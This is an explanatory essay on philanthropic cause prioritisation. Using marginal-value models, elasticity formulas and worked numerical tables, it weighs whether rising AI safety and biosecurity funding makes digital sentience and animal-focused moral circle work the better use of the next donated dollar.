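# Does the growth of AI safety funding make moral circle work the better use of the next dollar?

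## The argument and the causes it compares

*Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) defines longtermism roughly as the view that improving the long-term future is one of the main moral priorities of our time. The usual argument is that vastly more beings may live in the future than are alive now, so a small but lasting change to how their lives go could outweigh a large benefit today. Most longtermist money has gone to preventing catastrophes from AI and pandemics. Much less has gone to moral circle work, which tries to win moral consideration for more kinds of beings, such as animals and possibly sentient AI systems.

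Spending on catastrophe prevention has grown several-fold since 2024. Some longtermists think this growth has used up the best opportunities there, and that an extra dollar would now do more good in moral circle work. The claim is about the next dollar at present funding levels, so someone can accept it and still believe that AI safety matters more overall.

### What the money pays for

AI safety is work to keep advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm. Much of it concerns alignment, the problem of getting a system to pursue the goals its designers intend. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes $160 million in funding for Resolution, a new organisation in which Geoffrey Irving leads alignment research. The project is typical of recent AI safety work but unusually large. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late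 2025, is a large grantmaker that gets most of its money from one foundation, Good Ventures.

Biosecurity aims to stop natural or engineered pathogens from causing a global disaster. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) outlines a plan against engineered pandemics that includes elastomeric respirators, which are tight-fitting, reusable masks with replaceable filters. These would let people keep working while a dangerous pathogen spreads.

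On the moral circle side, people working on digital sentience (also called "digital minds" or "AI welfare") study whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally, and what would follow if they could. In 2025 Longview Philanthropy, a grantmaker, set up a Digital Sentience Consortium with two other funders. The consortium funds research fellowships, applied projects, and people who want to move into the field.

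Longtermist animal advocacy is animal advocacy chosen for its effect on how society treats animals and other non-humans in the far future. That aim changes the choice of projects a good deal. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Longtermism and animal advocacy*, it matters less whether a welfare reform arrives in 2025 or 2030, and more whether concern for animals lasts, avoids a permanent backlash and eventually reaches invertebrates, wild animals and perhaps artificial minds. Animal Ethics, an advocacy group that works on these neglected beings, has released a Hindi-language course on wild animal advocacy and in late 2025 was preparing a documentary on AI and animals.

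Advocates often treat digital sentience and animal advocacy as one project. *The state of the AIxAnimals field* (2026) argues that if AI systems treat animals badly, people have built systems that do not value sentience, which is a bad sign for digital minds too. But the Center for Reducing Suffering concedes that nobody knows whether concern for animals carries over to artificial beings. Good evidence for funding one of these causes is therefore only weak evidence for funding the other.

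Comparing causes of such different breadth can also mislead. 80,000 Hours, a career advice group, points out in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* that carefully chosen narrow problems tend to rate higher than broad ones. "Combating malaria" will look better than "global health" because malaria is an especially promising part of global health. Digital sentience is a narrow problem, while "AI safety" covers hundreds of projects of uneven quality. A donor who compares the best digital sentience grant with the typical AI safety grant unintentionally biases the comparison toward digital sentience.

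### Average value, marginal value and related terms

The average value of a field's spending is everything the field achieves divided by everything it spends. Its marginal value is what one more dollar, or one more worker, achieves given what people already spend. One field can have a higher average value than another but a lower marginal value. As an invented example, suppose we could measure good in units, and that a large field spends $100 million a year while a small one spends $5 million.

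| Spending | Units of good per $1 million |
|---|---|
| Large field, first $20 million | 10 |
| Large field, next $30 million | 5 |
| Large field, last $50 million | 2 |
| Small field, all $5 million | 3 |

The large field produces 450 units, an average of 4.5 per million, while the small field averages 3. But the large field's funders took the best projects first, so another million there buys about 2 units at most. Another million in the small field buys 3 if it has more projects like its current ones. A donor with a new million to give should compare these marginal returns rather than the averages.

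When the large field spent only $20 million, its next million bought 5 units, so the large field was the right choice. Growth reversed the answer, although neither problem became more or less important. Todd's *Despite billions of extra funding* (2021) argues generally that donors should ask about cost-effectiveness at the margin, not about how much money is available. The table leaves out Todd's qualification that people keep discovering new opportunities, and that if they do so fast enough, marginal value need not fall much as money arrives.

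Room for more funding is how much more money an organisation or field could use before its value per dollar drops below a stated level. That level is usually the funding bar, the lowest cost-effectiveness at which a funder will still make a grant. GiveWell (2021), which evaluates charities, gives the example of a year in which it finds $10 million of malaria programmes that do eight times as much good per dollar as giving cash to poor people, and $20 million of cash transfers. The room for more funding is $10 million if the bar is eight times cash, and would be $30 million if the bar were cash itself. A claim that AI safety has room for another billion dollars therefore means little without a stated bar.

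A funder with more money than it can spend on grants that meet its current bar may lower the bar, but it may also save the money for a later year, as GiveWell did in 2021. A falling bar is good evidence that marginal value has fallen, but a steady bar is weaker evidence that it hasn't, because the funder may be saving its surplus.

Neglectedness is how few resources a problem receives. It is used as a sign that extra resources would go far because, as in the table, early funders pick the best opportunities. But 80,000 Hours notes that this proxy works only if others have neglected the problem for bad reasons, such as not caring about the beings affected. They may instead have looked hard at the problem and seen no way to make progress.

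A talent bottleneck is a shortage of suitable people that limits what extra money can achieve. GiveWell used to cite Smile Train, a surgery charity that it judged to be short of skilled surgeons rather than funds. More donations to such a charity may pay for very few extra operations.

### The premises and the evidence for each

With these terms the argument runs as follows:

1. Funding for AI safety and biosecurity has grown greatly.
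2. Returns diminish: within a field, each further dollar achieves less than the one before.
3. Funding for moral circle work has grown less.
4. Before this growth, the two kinds of work were close enough in marginal value for the change to reverse their order.

Therefore the next dollar should go to moral circle work.

Published versions of the argument are looser. MacAskill's *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025) says that people who go into neglected areas such as AI welfare would generally add more than marginal workers in technical AI safety. This is close to the argument above but concerns people more than money. Grover's *With the influx of new funding, don't hunt for new problems* (2026) urges donors to give far more of the coming philanthropic money to animals, including work on AI and animals. But Grover's main reason is the number of animals that suffer, which would be a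 reason to fund animal work whether or not AI safety funding had grown.

Grant records and funders' announcements provide evidence about premise 1, that funding for AI safety and biosecurity is growing. This looks like the safest of the four premises, since Coefficient Giving alone expects its AI commitments to grow from $168 million in 2024 to over $1 billion in 2026. But longtermists care more about the total that people will ever spend on a problem than about spending in any single year. Todd infers that new money lowers expected returns only if it exceeds what donors already expected. A donor who foresaw the boom in 2023 should have lowered their estimate of AI safety's returns then, and has less reason to change their giving now.

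Premise 2, diminishing returns, is hard to test inside these fields because nobody can count the catastrophes that a grant averted. The better measurements come from science and global health, where researchers can count papers or lives saved, but applying them here requires an argument that AI safety behaves similarly. It also matters how fast returns diminish. If the large field's last $50 million had bought 4 units per million, its next million might still buy more than the 3 units it would buy in the small field, in which case the conclusion would be false even though premise 2 was true.

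Grant records also bear on premise 3, that moral circle funding has grown more slowly than AI safety funding. If each doubling of spending cuts marginal value by the same fraction in both fields, then growth from $2 million to $10 million reduces marginal value by the same fraction as growth from $200 million to $1 billion. Premise 3 therefore has to be about proportional growth. It can easily be false of a small cause, whose funding can multiply as quickly as a large cause's while remaining small in dollars.

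No measurement exists for premise 4, that the two kinds of work were close before the boom. The best substitute is what funders and donors say about where they would put extra money, but those statements mix forecasts with values. Staffing records show whether either field can turn new money into work. If moral circle groups have nobody to hire, the next dollar may do little there even if all four premises are true.

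The conclusion also compares only two options. A donor could save the money, or give it to a third cause.

### Why premise 4 depends on ethical views

The value of preventing extinction depends on how good the future would be and on whether the absence of future people is a loss. Thornley's *Summary* of Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill's case for longtermism gives two reasons to doubt that extinction would be so terrible. First, on a person-affecting view, morality is about making lives go well, not creating more good lives, so the loss of future generations counts for much less. Second, anyone who expects the long-run future to be bad on balance may think early extinction is the lesser evil. Doubts about how good the future will be have also been part of the case for expanding the moral circle since at least 2018.

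These views do not hit all catastrophe prevention equally. As Thornley explains, Greaves and MacAskill hold that giving a future superintelligence the right values matters on all plausible moral views, since it lowers the chance of a future full of bad lives. So pessimism about the future is a bigger problem for the longtermist case for respirators than for some kinds of alignment research. (Pandemic preparedness also saves people alive today, which is a separate reason to fund it.)

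The value of moral circle work rises with the weight a person gives to animals and artificial minds, and falls if future people would come to care about them anyway. Some hope that moral reflection will lead later generations to care about all sentient beings, but the Center for Reducing Suffering argues that economic pressure or selfish interests may shape the future instead. That disagreement is about facts, at least in principle, but how much a shrimp or a computer program should count is not a factual question.

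Someone who thinks survival is worth half as much as the table assumes would halve the large field's figures. Its next million was then worth 2.5 units before the growth and is worth 1 now, so the small field, at 3, was always ahead. Someone who thinks survival is worth twice as much gets 10 before and 4 now, so the large field is still ahead. The funding boom changes the decision only for people whose values lie somewhere between these two. Surveys could partly answer how many longtermists that describes, but no grant database can show which of them have the right values. Premise 4 can therefore be true for one careful donor and false for another, even if neither is wrong about the facts.

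### A small donor, a large foundation and a job seeker

A small donor can take the margin as given, because a few thousand dollars will not change it. Todd gives the example of a $1,000 gift to an AI safety centre that a large foundation also supports. Either the centre's budget grows by $1,000, or the foundation gives the centre $1,000 less and spends that money elsewhere. In both cases, the gift does about as much good as the foundation's own last $1,000. *Risk-neutral donors should plan to make bets at the margin* treats this as a minimum, since a small donor can sometimes find something better.

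That floor weakens the argument a little. Coefficient Giving says it can typically point outside funders to AI safety opportunities that are 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety money, partly because Good Ventures is not well placed to support some groups. Coefficient Giving is trying to attract those funders, so its estimate deserves some discount. But if it is even roughly right, a small donor should compare moral circle work with these opportunities rather than with the last dollar of a billion-dollar programme.

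"The next dollar" is a poor unit for a large foundation, because its spending changes what further dollars can achieve. A foundation that puts $50 million into a field with a $5 million budget will use up the good projects as it goes, so the argument could hold for its first million dollars and fail for its fiftieth. It may also have to create the organisations it wants to fund. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) reports that this takes far more staff time per dollar than other grantmaking. The effort sometimes produces large results. Coefficient Giving made a first grant of $250,000 in 2019 to what became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The first cohort had five fellows, and the programme now takes around 100 at a time. An assessment of the first cohort's immediate output would have missed most of the grant's value.

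A foundation can also act on the argument by moving money between causes until the last dollar does equal good in each. If every large funder did this well and shared the small donor's values, the small donor could not do more good by switching causes. Coefficient Giving describes equalising returns within cause areas and only "sometimes" across them, so a gap in returns between AI safety and moral circle work could persist.

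Growth in AI safety funding could make the field a worse place for a donation but a better place for a career, because money and workers are complements. When a field has plenty of money and too few people, an extra dollar does less and an extra capable person does more. Coefficient Giving writes that AI safety and biosecurity have more promising projects than people to work on them.

MacAskill nonetheless favours the neglected areas for people who can make them more concrete, because so few recruits are available. In the same essay, he warns that these areas can absorb far fewer people for now, and he expects most of those interested to follow other careers and switch later. Bella Forristal, introducing Fenwick's article on the moral status of digital minds on the 80,000 Hours podcast, also says that there are often few roles available. Personal fit matters too. 80,000 Hours estimates that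 top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the median impact, though it also thinks that the choice of problem may be the biggest factor in how much good a career does.

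## How marginal value falls as a field grows: the model and a worked comparison

How much a funding boom lowers marginal value depends on how fast returns diminish. The usual place to start is a formula that 80,000 Hours uses to compare causes, developed from a framework that Coefficient Giving created. It splits the good done by an extra dollar into importance (or scale), tractability (or solvability) and neglectedness. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* writes the three as ratios:

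- Importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- Tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

Multiplying them cancels the percentages and leaves good done ÷ extra dollar, which is marginal value.

As an invented example, suppose that solving 1% of a problem does 10 units of good, that a 1% increase in spending solves 0.1% of it, and that people spend $10 million a year on it. Another $1 million is a 10% increase, so it solves 1% of the problem and does 10 units of good. If people already spent $20 million, the same $1 million would be a 5% increase and would do 5 units of good. Returns diminish as the problem becomes less neglected, because a dollar is a smaller percentage of a bigger budget.

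That only works if tractability stays the same as the field grows. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* points out that the formula is true by definition, so it can't predict future returns on its own. For example, if each load of rubbish in a backyard costs about as much to haul away as the last, a 1% increase in a large budget removes more rubbish than a 1% increase in a small one. Tractability then rises as fast as neglectedness falls, so marginal value doesn't change.

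If importance and tractability stay constant, marginal value is inversely proportional to spending, and the total good grows with the logarithm of spending. Each doubling of spending then does the same amount of good. Going from $500 million to $1 billion does as much good as going from $10 million to $20 million, but costs 50 times as much.

### Why returns might be logarithmic

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made a theoretical case for this pattern in a series of essays in 2014 and 2015. Cotton-Barratt's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014) begins with a single problem that pays off only when someone solves it, such as building an economical fusion reactor. Nobody knows how much work the solution needs, even to the nearest factor of ten. Cotton-Barratt approximates that ignorance by picking a lower limit x and an upper limit y,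 and treating every doubling of difficulty between them as equally likely. The chance of success by the time a field has spent z is then:

log(z/x) ÷ log(y/x)

Suppose the solution could cost anything from $1 million to $1 billion. That range contains about ten doublings, so each doubling of total spending adds about 10 percentage points to the chance of success. Before any money is spent, the chance that the zth dollar will solve the problem is proportional to 1/z.

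A donor who arrives later also knows that the money spent so far has not solved the problem. This rules out the easy cases, so the next dollar is somewhat more likely to succeed than it looked from the start. In the same example, the next $1 million has about a 2.1% chance of solving the problem if the first $10 million has failed, and about a 0.43% chance if the first $100 million has failed. A tenfold rise in spending therefore cuts the value of the next million only about fivefold.

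The width of the range of possible difficulties also matters. A donor who is sure that alignment needs slightly more work than the world has planned will think that a little extra work is worth nearly as much as solving the whole problem. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* warns against this reasoning. If the difficulty could lie anywhere in a thousandfold range, doubling the total effort adds about 10 percentage points to the chance of success, and in a millionfold range it adds about 5.

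Most causes contain many problems, though, and a companion essay by Cotton-Barratt extends the argument to whole fields. Suppose that the difficulties of a field's problems are spread evenly over several orders of magnitude, and that solving a hard problem does as much good as solving an easy one. Then there are roughly as many $10 million problems as $1 million problems. The harder batch costs ten times as much and does the same good, so returns are again logarithmic. Cotton-Barratt excludes fields in which one discovery matters far more than all the others, since returns there would come in a single jump.

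The pattern roughly holds for different ways of choosing problems. Cotton-Barratt modelled a field of 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last, with researchers working on all of them at once. When total resources grew from 200 to 1,000 units, marginal returns fell to about a quarter of their earlier level, while logarithmic returns would have fallen to a fifth. From 1,000 to 2,000 units, they fell by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2, because the field was running out of problems. With 200 problems, the same increase reduced them by a factor of 1.9. Cotton-Barratt doubts that real fields run out like this, since more work usually raises more questions.

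The approximation is weakest near the beginning and end of a field, and digital sentience work is near its beginning. A commenter on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* calls logarithmic returns "essentially an ignorance prior", meaning a default for people who know little about a problem's structure. The commenter's counterexample is the first COVID vaccine. Raising spending from $1 million to $2 million did not have an appreciable chance of getting a vaccine to billions of people, but raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion did.

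### A formula with an adjustable rate

Returns can diminish faster or more slowly than logarithmically. A more general formula allows for this:

marginal value = k × S^(−η)

Here S is spending on the cause, and η is the elasticity of returns, which measures how fast marginal value falls as spending grows. The constant k combines the cause's importance and tractability, and equals what the next dollar would achieve if spending were one unit, say $1 million. When η = 1, the model is the 80,000 Hours formula with constant tractability.

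| η | Marginal value left after spending doubles | After spending grows sixfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 41% |
| 1 | 50% | 17% |
| 2 | 25% | 3% |

*Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* derives this curve from the supply of things to fund. ("Isoelastic" means that η is the same at every level of spending.) Suppose that halving a funder's bar always doubles the amount it can spend on opportunities above the bar. If it funds the best opportunities first, doubling its spending halves the marginal value of that spending, so η is 1. If halving the bar quadruples the amount, η is 0.5. In general, when the amount funders can spend on opportunities with a cost-effectiveness above x is proportional to x^(−α), η equals 1/α.

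So η is low in a field with many unfunded projects that are only slightly worse than the funded ones. Cotton-Barratt, commenting on that derivation, still favours the logarithmic model for research breakthroughs, but suggests that funders may find "lots and lots of opportunities to fund mediocre research", which would make returns to research *funding* diminish more slowly. Coefficient Giving used an η of 0.375 for GiveWell's grants and has treated returns to grantmaking as logarithmic (η = 1) by default, so 0.5 and 1 are reasonable values to try.

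The formula cannot hold all the way down to zero spending, because at η = 1 or above it would make the first dollars in a field infinitely valuable.

### Sixfold growth against threefold growth

Write *a* for AI safety and biosecurity and *m* for moral circle work, and suppose that both have the same η. The value of the next dollar in moral circle work, relative to the next dollar in AI safety, is:

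(k_m ÷ k_a) × (S_a ÷ S_m)^η

Now let AI safety spending grow by a factor G_a and moral circle spending by a factor G_m. Dividing the new ratio by the old one cancels both k's and both starting budgets, as long as the k's haven't changed:

shift toward moral circle work = (G_a ÷ G_m)^η

Because the starting budgets cancel, premise 3 has to be about proportional growth.

In an example with invented figures, AI safety funding grows sixfold, from $100 million to $600 million a year, while moral circle funding grows threefold, from $5 million to $15 million. The shift is 2 at η = 1 and about 1.4 at η = 0.5. The table gives some variations.

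| AI safety growth | Moral circle growth | Shift at η = 1 | Shift at η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6× | none | 6 | 2.4 |
| 6× | 3× | 2 | 1.4 |
| 6× | 6× | 1 (no shift) | 1 (no shift) |
| 6× | 10× | 0.6 | 0.77 |
| 6×, and k_a doubles | 3× | 1 (no shift) | 0.71 |

In the row with tenfold growth, moral circle work has grown by a larger factor than AI safety. The value of the next dollar to AI safety has therefore risen relative to moral circle work, even though AI safety gained far more dollars.

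The last row covers a donor who decides that dangerous AI is nearer than expected, and that AI safety work is therefore twice as valuable at any given level of spending. This cancels a shift of 2 completely. At η = 0.5 it more than cancels the shift, and AI safety comes out further ahead than before the boom. The funding boom and the change in k may well have the same cause, since rapid progress in AI both creates wealthy donors and alarms them. Anyone who counts the money but not the reason for it will overestimate the shift. (If the same progress also makes digital sentience work twice as urgent, k_m doubles too and the original shift returns.)

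A shift changes the decision only if it is larger than AI safety's lead before the boom. If the next dollar in AI safety was then L times as valuable as the next dollar in moral circle work, moral circle work becomes the better use when G_a ÷ G_m exceeds L^(1/η).

| AI safety's lead before the boom | Relative growth needed at η = 1 | At η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 1.5× | 2.25× |
| 3× | 3× | 9× |
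| 10× | 10× | 100× |

After sixfold growth in AI safety funding and threefold growth in moral circle funding, a donor who had put AI safety's lead at 1.5 should therefore switch to moral circle work if η is 1, but not if it is 0.5. A donor who had put the lead at 10 should stay with AI safety at either value of η. For that donor, the accuracy of the original estimate matters much more than the sixfold growth.

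Estimates of that lead are very rough. 80,000 Hours scores causes on a scale where two points mean a tenfold difference, and treats a gap of three points (about thirtyfold) or less as closer to a tie. A twofold shift is worth 0.6 points. Some of the uncertainty is about tractability, though probably less than people assume. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* uses as its baseline a problem with a 10% chance of being solved per doubling of resources. A problem ten times less tractable would need about a thousand times the resources to reach the same 10%, and according to the essay, most problems that are solvable in theory are easier than that. Most of the disagreement about k is then about importance, and much of that comes from differing ethical views.

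The shift still matters. A donor whose best guess was close to a tie should act on a factor of 2, because the original guess could be wrong in either direction.

### Yearly or cumulative spending

The figures above measure S as spending per year. Whether that is the right measure depends on how long the results of the work last. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* contrasts malaria nets with a malaria vaccine. Nets last about two years, so the value of another net depends on how many others people hand out in the same period. A vaccine has to be invented only once, so the value of more research depends on all the research already done on it.

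If spending has always grown at a steady rate, cumulative spending grows at that same rate, so it makes no difference whether the model uses yearly or cumulative spending. The choice matters when growth speeds up, as in a boom. Suppose AI safety received $100 million in each of five years, then $300 million and $600 million in the next two. Over those last two years, yearly spending grew sixfold, but cumulative spending grew only 2.8-fold, from $500 million to $1.4 billion.

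The result for moral circle work then depends on its age. Suppose it also went from $5 million a year to $10 million and then $15 million:

| Moral circle work before the boom | Cumulative growth | Shift at η = 1 | Shift at η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five years at $5 million | 2× | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Two years at $5 million | 3.5× | 0.8 | 0.9 |

In the younger field, a few years of modest growth add up to more than everything before them. The shift reverses even though the yearly figures for the boom are the same in both rows.

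Alignment research looks more like the vaccine, since a result stays available once published. But findings about the AI systems of 2018 may be of little use for those of 2026, so old spending should probably count for less than its full amount. Research on digital sentience has the same problem to some degree. A public campaign may be more like the malaria nets if people forget it, though longtermist advocates choose campaigns in the hope that the effects will last.

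Cumulative spending isn't always the right measure for research, either. Cotton-Barratt's *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014) considers problems that other funders will probably solve eventually. There an extra dollar mainly brings the solution forward, and it brings it forward by less when the yearly budget is large. If p is the chance of success by the time total spending reaches y, B the yearly benefit of a solution, R yearly spending and z spending to date, Cotton-Barratt's simplest estimate of the benefit per dollar is:

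p × B ÷ (R × ln(y/z))

For fusion power, Cotton-Barratt assumes a benefit of $1,000 billion a year, spending of $5 billion a year, and a 50% chance of success by the time total spending reaches 100 times its present level. These assumptions give about $22 of benefit per dollar. The formula includes importance, tractability and neglectedness, with neglectedness expressed as one divided by yearly spending.

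This reasoning suits fusion because a later solution is still worth having. Alignment research, however, may have to succeed before someone builds a dangerous system. If so, the relevant S is everything people will spend before then, including money that nobody has given yet.

### When the two causes have different elasticities

η may differ between the two causes. AI safety is broad, so when one kind of project is fully funded, funders can move to another, which should keep its η low. Digital sentience has fewer kinds of project, and they might be fully funded sooner. But 80,000 Hours thinks returns can sometimes increase while fewer than about 100 people work on an issue, in which case extra money would raise the value of the next dollar for a while.

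With separate elasticities the shift becomes:

G_a^(η_a) ÷ G_m^(η_m)

Suppose again that AI safety funding grows sixfold and moral circle funding threefold. If η is 1 for AI safety and 0.5 for moral circle work, the shift is about 3.5. If the values are reversed, it is about 0.8, which favours AI safety. When η differs between the causes, the comparison can change even if both grow at the same rate. If both grow sixfold, the shift is about 2.4 when moral circle work has the lower η and about 0.4 when AI safety does.

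Plausible differences in η can therefore reverse the conclusion, even when everyone agrees on the growth figures. Researchers have measured η in some other fields but not in these two.

### How much money should move

A large funder has to decide how much to give each cause as well as which one should get the next dollar. *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (Oehlsen, 2024) describes two frameworks Open Philanthropy used for this in its global health and wellbeing work: assessing importance, neglectedness and tractability, and equalising marginal returns. Open Philanthropy also built a spreadsheet for dividing a budget among categories, with isoelastic returns in each.

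For these two causes, equalising returns means moving money until:

k_m × S_m^(−η) = k_a × S_a^(−η)

Rearranging gives the best split:

S_m ÷ S_a = (k_m ÷ k_a)^(1/η)

This example uses the invented budgets of $600 million for AI safety and $15 million for moral circle work, with η = 1 and k for moral circle work set at one-thirtieth of k for AI safety. Before the boom, the next dollar in moral circle work was worth two-thirds as much as one in AI safety. Now it is worth a third more, so the order has reversed, as the argument implies. But the best split of the $615 million is 30 to 1, or about $595 million for AI safety and $20 million for moral circle work. Reaching that split requires moving about $5 million, less than 1% of the AI safety budget.

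So little money moves because the receiving field is small. An extra $5 million is a third of its budget and uses up the whole advantage, while AI safety hardly notices the loss. A larger advantage justifies a larger move:

| Value of the next moral circle dollar, relative to AI safety | Best moral circle budget at η = 1 | At η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.33× | $20 million | $26 million |
| 2× | $29 million | $56 million |
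| 4× | $56 million | $176 million |

Even when the next dollar does four times as much good in moral circle work, most of the money should stay in AI safety. Moving all of it would be right only if η were zero. For a given advantage, a lower η calls for a larger transfer, because returns diminish more slowly and the advantage lasts longer as money arrives. But a lower η also means that the growth in AI safety funding created less of an advantage. An argument from funding growth needs a high η to show that the advantage is large and a low η to justify a large transfer.

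Going from $15 million to $176 million would also require organisations and staff that may not exist.

### Small donors and future money

A small donor faces nearly constant returns. At η = 1, a $10,000 gift to a field that spends $15 million lowers marginal value there by less than 0.1%. The donor therefore does more good by giving the whole amount to the better cause than by splitting it.

*Counterfactual Giving* makes the same point about charity in general. Americans gave $557 billion in 2023, and the median lawyer earned $145,760. A lawyer who gave away all of it would have added less than a third of a millionth to the total. Even at a well-known organisation such as the American Civil Liberties Union or the Metropolitan Opera, the gift would have changed the organisation's total by less than a third of one percent. Obscure organisations are the exception. A $10,000 gift to a digital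 sentience group with a $50,000 budget increases that budget by 20%, so the donor should ask what the group would do with the money.

Small donors can also close the gap if enough of them act on the same argument. If 500 people each move $10,000 to moral circle work, they move $5 million, which was the entire gap in the example above, and a 501st donor should not follow them. Each donor therefore needs some idea of what the others are about to do.

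The same goes for donors in later years. Many employees of the AI company Anthropic sympathise with effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, and the company was reportedly considering a stock-market listing at a valuation of around $300 billion. In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025), Jeff Kaufman expected that these employees might soon have billions of dollars to give, and that donations made before then would go further.

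Kaufman imagines a charity that will receive $1 million from others this year and $10 million next year. A donor with $200,000 could give it all now, bringing the totals to $1.2 million and $10 million, or split it evenly between the years, bringing them to $1.1 million and $10.1 million. The $100,000 that differs between these options would increase the charity's funding by 9% this year or 1% next year. If value depends on yearly spending and k is the same in both years, the formula implies that this $100,000 is nearly nine times as valuable this year as next year at η = 1, and about three times as valuable at η = 0.5.

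In a reply to a comment on the post, Kaufman emphasises smooth growth. Organisations take time to expand, so a charity can do more with $1.2 million followed by $10 million than with a steeper jump. Donations that prepare a group to use later money well are especially valuable. One commenter applies this to animal welfare, where high-risk projects started now could be ready when more funding arrives.

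Kaufman concedes that Anthropic could fail, that it could take years to go public, and that its employees might prefer other causes. Another commenter objects that large funders should already have moved their own money between years until a dollar did equal good in each. If they had forecast the new donations correctly, giving early would do little extra good. Giving early is therefore a bet that large funders such as Coefficient Giving have underestimated the coming money, or can't spend faster before it arrives.

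The effect of expected money on the choice between causes again depends on how spending is measured. Suppose that most of the new money will go to AI safety. If only yearly spending matters, next year's influx does not reduce the value of an AI safety grant today, and a donor might fund AI safety now and moral circle work later. If total spending before a deadline matters, the expected influx has already lowered the value of today's grant.

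On that second view, the donor should put the change in the expected total into the formula. Suppose a donor used to expect $4 billion of AI safety spending before the deadline and now expects $6 billion, while the expected total for moral circle work has risen from $100 million to $120 million. The totals have grown by factors of 1.5 and 1.2, so the shift toward moral circle work is a factor of 1.25 at η = 1 and about 1.1 at η = 0.5, even if AI safety's yearly budget has grown sixfold.

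## Whether neglected causes offer more per dollar: the arguments

Donors can rarely estimate what a cause's next dollar would achieve, but they can usually find out roughly how many people work on it and what they spend. Neglectedness is therefore a useful shortcut, because if funders take the best projects first, a small field should still have some of its best projects left to fund. A young field may also lack cheap resources that everyone later builds on, such as a first training course or a list of open questions.

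80,000 Hours gives another reason for people to spread out as a community grows: what they learn by trying a new area is worth more when many others could act on it. The same should hold for money. If donors with billions of dollars are about to choose causes, an early grant that shows whether digital sentience work can use money well could redirect far more than it cost. This would hold even if returns to AI safety funding hadn't diminished.

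Low spending on a cause is only a clue that promising interventions remain, though. Oesterheld (2020), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, distinguishes which promising interventions remain in a cause from how much society has already invested in it. People usually measure the investment because it is easier, but Oesterheld argues that it is hard to infer from past investment which interventions remain.

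### Anthis and MacAskill on neglected ways to improve the future

Jacy Reese Anthis, a co-founder of the Sentience Institute, a think tank that studies moral circle expansion, made an early version of the argument in 2018. Anthis tentatively favoured moral circle expansion over AI alignment, partly because the far future might not be very good in expectation and partly because moral circle expansion was so neglected. Numerous organisations worked on alignment, but Anthis knew of only one in effective altruism, the Sentience Institute itself, that explicitly worked to expand the moral circle for the sake of the far future.

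That count depends heavily on which work is included. Anthis also tried a wider definition, which included the near-term animal work that people focused on the moral circle rate most highly. Animal Charity Evaluators and its top-recommended charities had a combined budget of about $7.5 million in 2016, while all alignment work that year had a budget of about $6.6 million, by one estimate. By that measure, alignment was slightly more neglected, although its budgets seemed to be growing faster.

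Anthis expected the neglect of moral circle work to last, because people have selfish reasons to want AI systems under control and few selfish reasons to care about unfamiliar minds. The counterargument Anthis found most compelling was a guess that technical research is generally easier than social change. Earlier alignment work had also made new contributions more useful in some ways. A talented alignment researcher could find a job fairly easily, and some AI decision-makers were already interested in the results.

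Will MacAskill's argument covers more than the moral circle. His essay *Introducing Better Futures*, the first in a series from the research organisation Forethought, separates "Surviving", the chance of avoiding a near-worthless future, from "Flourishing", how good the future will be if we avoid one. Suppose the chance of Surviving is 80%, and a future in which we survive would be 10% as good as the best feasible one. Removing all the risk to survival would gain 20% × 10%, or 2% of the value of the best feasible future. Making the surviving futures as good as possible would gain 80% × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much.

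The series' supplement, Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), puts rough numbers on all three factors:

| Factor | Flourishing compared with Surviving |
|---|---|
| Scale | About 100 times greater |
| Neglectedness | 10 to 100 times greater |
| Tractability | 10 to 100 times lower |

Neglectedness and tractability roughly cancel, so the case for Flourishing depends on scale. Taken literally, the table favours Flourishing by a factor of about 100, but the supplement concludes only that the two are at least "in the same ballpark". It treats tractability as the least certain estimate and the one most likely to undermine the case. The scale estimate is also shaky, since with a 65% chance of Surviving and a future half as good as it could be, the scale of Flourishing is only 1.9 times that of Surviving.

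For MacAskill, then, the funding boom is secondary, because a sixfold rise in AI safety spending is smaller than the uncertainty in either the neglectedness or the tractability estimate. Work on flourishing also includes space governance and preventing small groups from using AI to seize power, so a donor could accept the whole argument and still not fund moral circle work.

In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill argues that ordinary incentives will fill many AI safety jobs without help from altruists. Technical AI safety researchers at some employers can start on about $1 million a year including equity, and fellowships train a steady supply of them. Few people are training for the other areas, and public campaigners earn much less and get more abuse. High salaries for AI safety researchers may also reduce what a donation buys in that field, if charities have to compete for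 the same people.

### Fields that informed funders have passed over

A field may be small because people looked at it and decided to fund something else. If well-informed funders who shared a donor's values had already equalised returns across the causes they funded, the donor would learn nothing about returns by comparing the sizes of those causes. The most neglected causes, those with no funding, would offer lower returns than the rest.

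Real funders fall well short of this, but the closer they come, the less a donor can learn from a cause's neglectedness. Adjusting for importance and tractability doesn't fully solve the problem, because other funders may know something about those factors that the donor doesn't.

The best reply is that funders have different values. Paul Christiano used a simple model to work out what this implies in 80,000 Hours' *Neglectedness and impact* (2014). In the model, society invests in each kind of good until the last dollar everywhere is worth the same by society's standards. If a donor cares ten times as much as society about animal suffering, and about as much as society about everything else, then the last dollar spent on animals does ten times as much good by that donor's standards as the last dollar spent elsewhere. More generally, caring K times as much about something should make investing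 in it about K times as effective.

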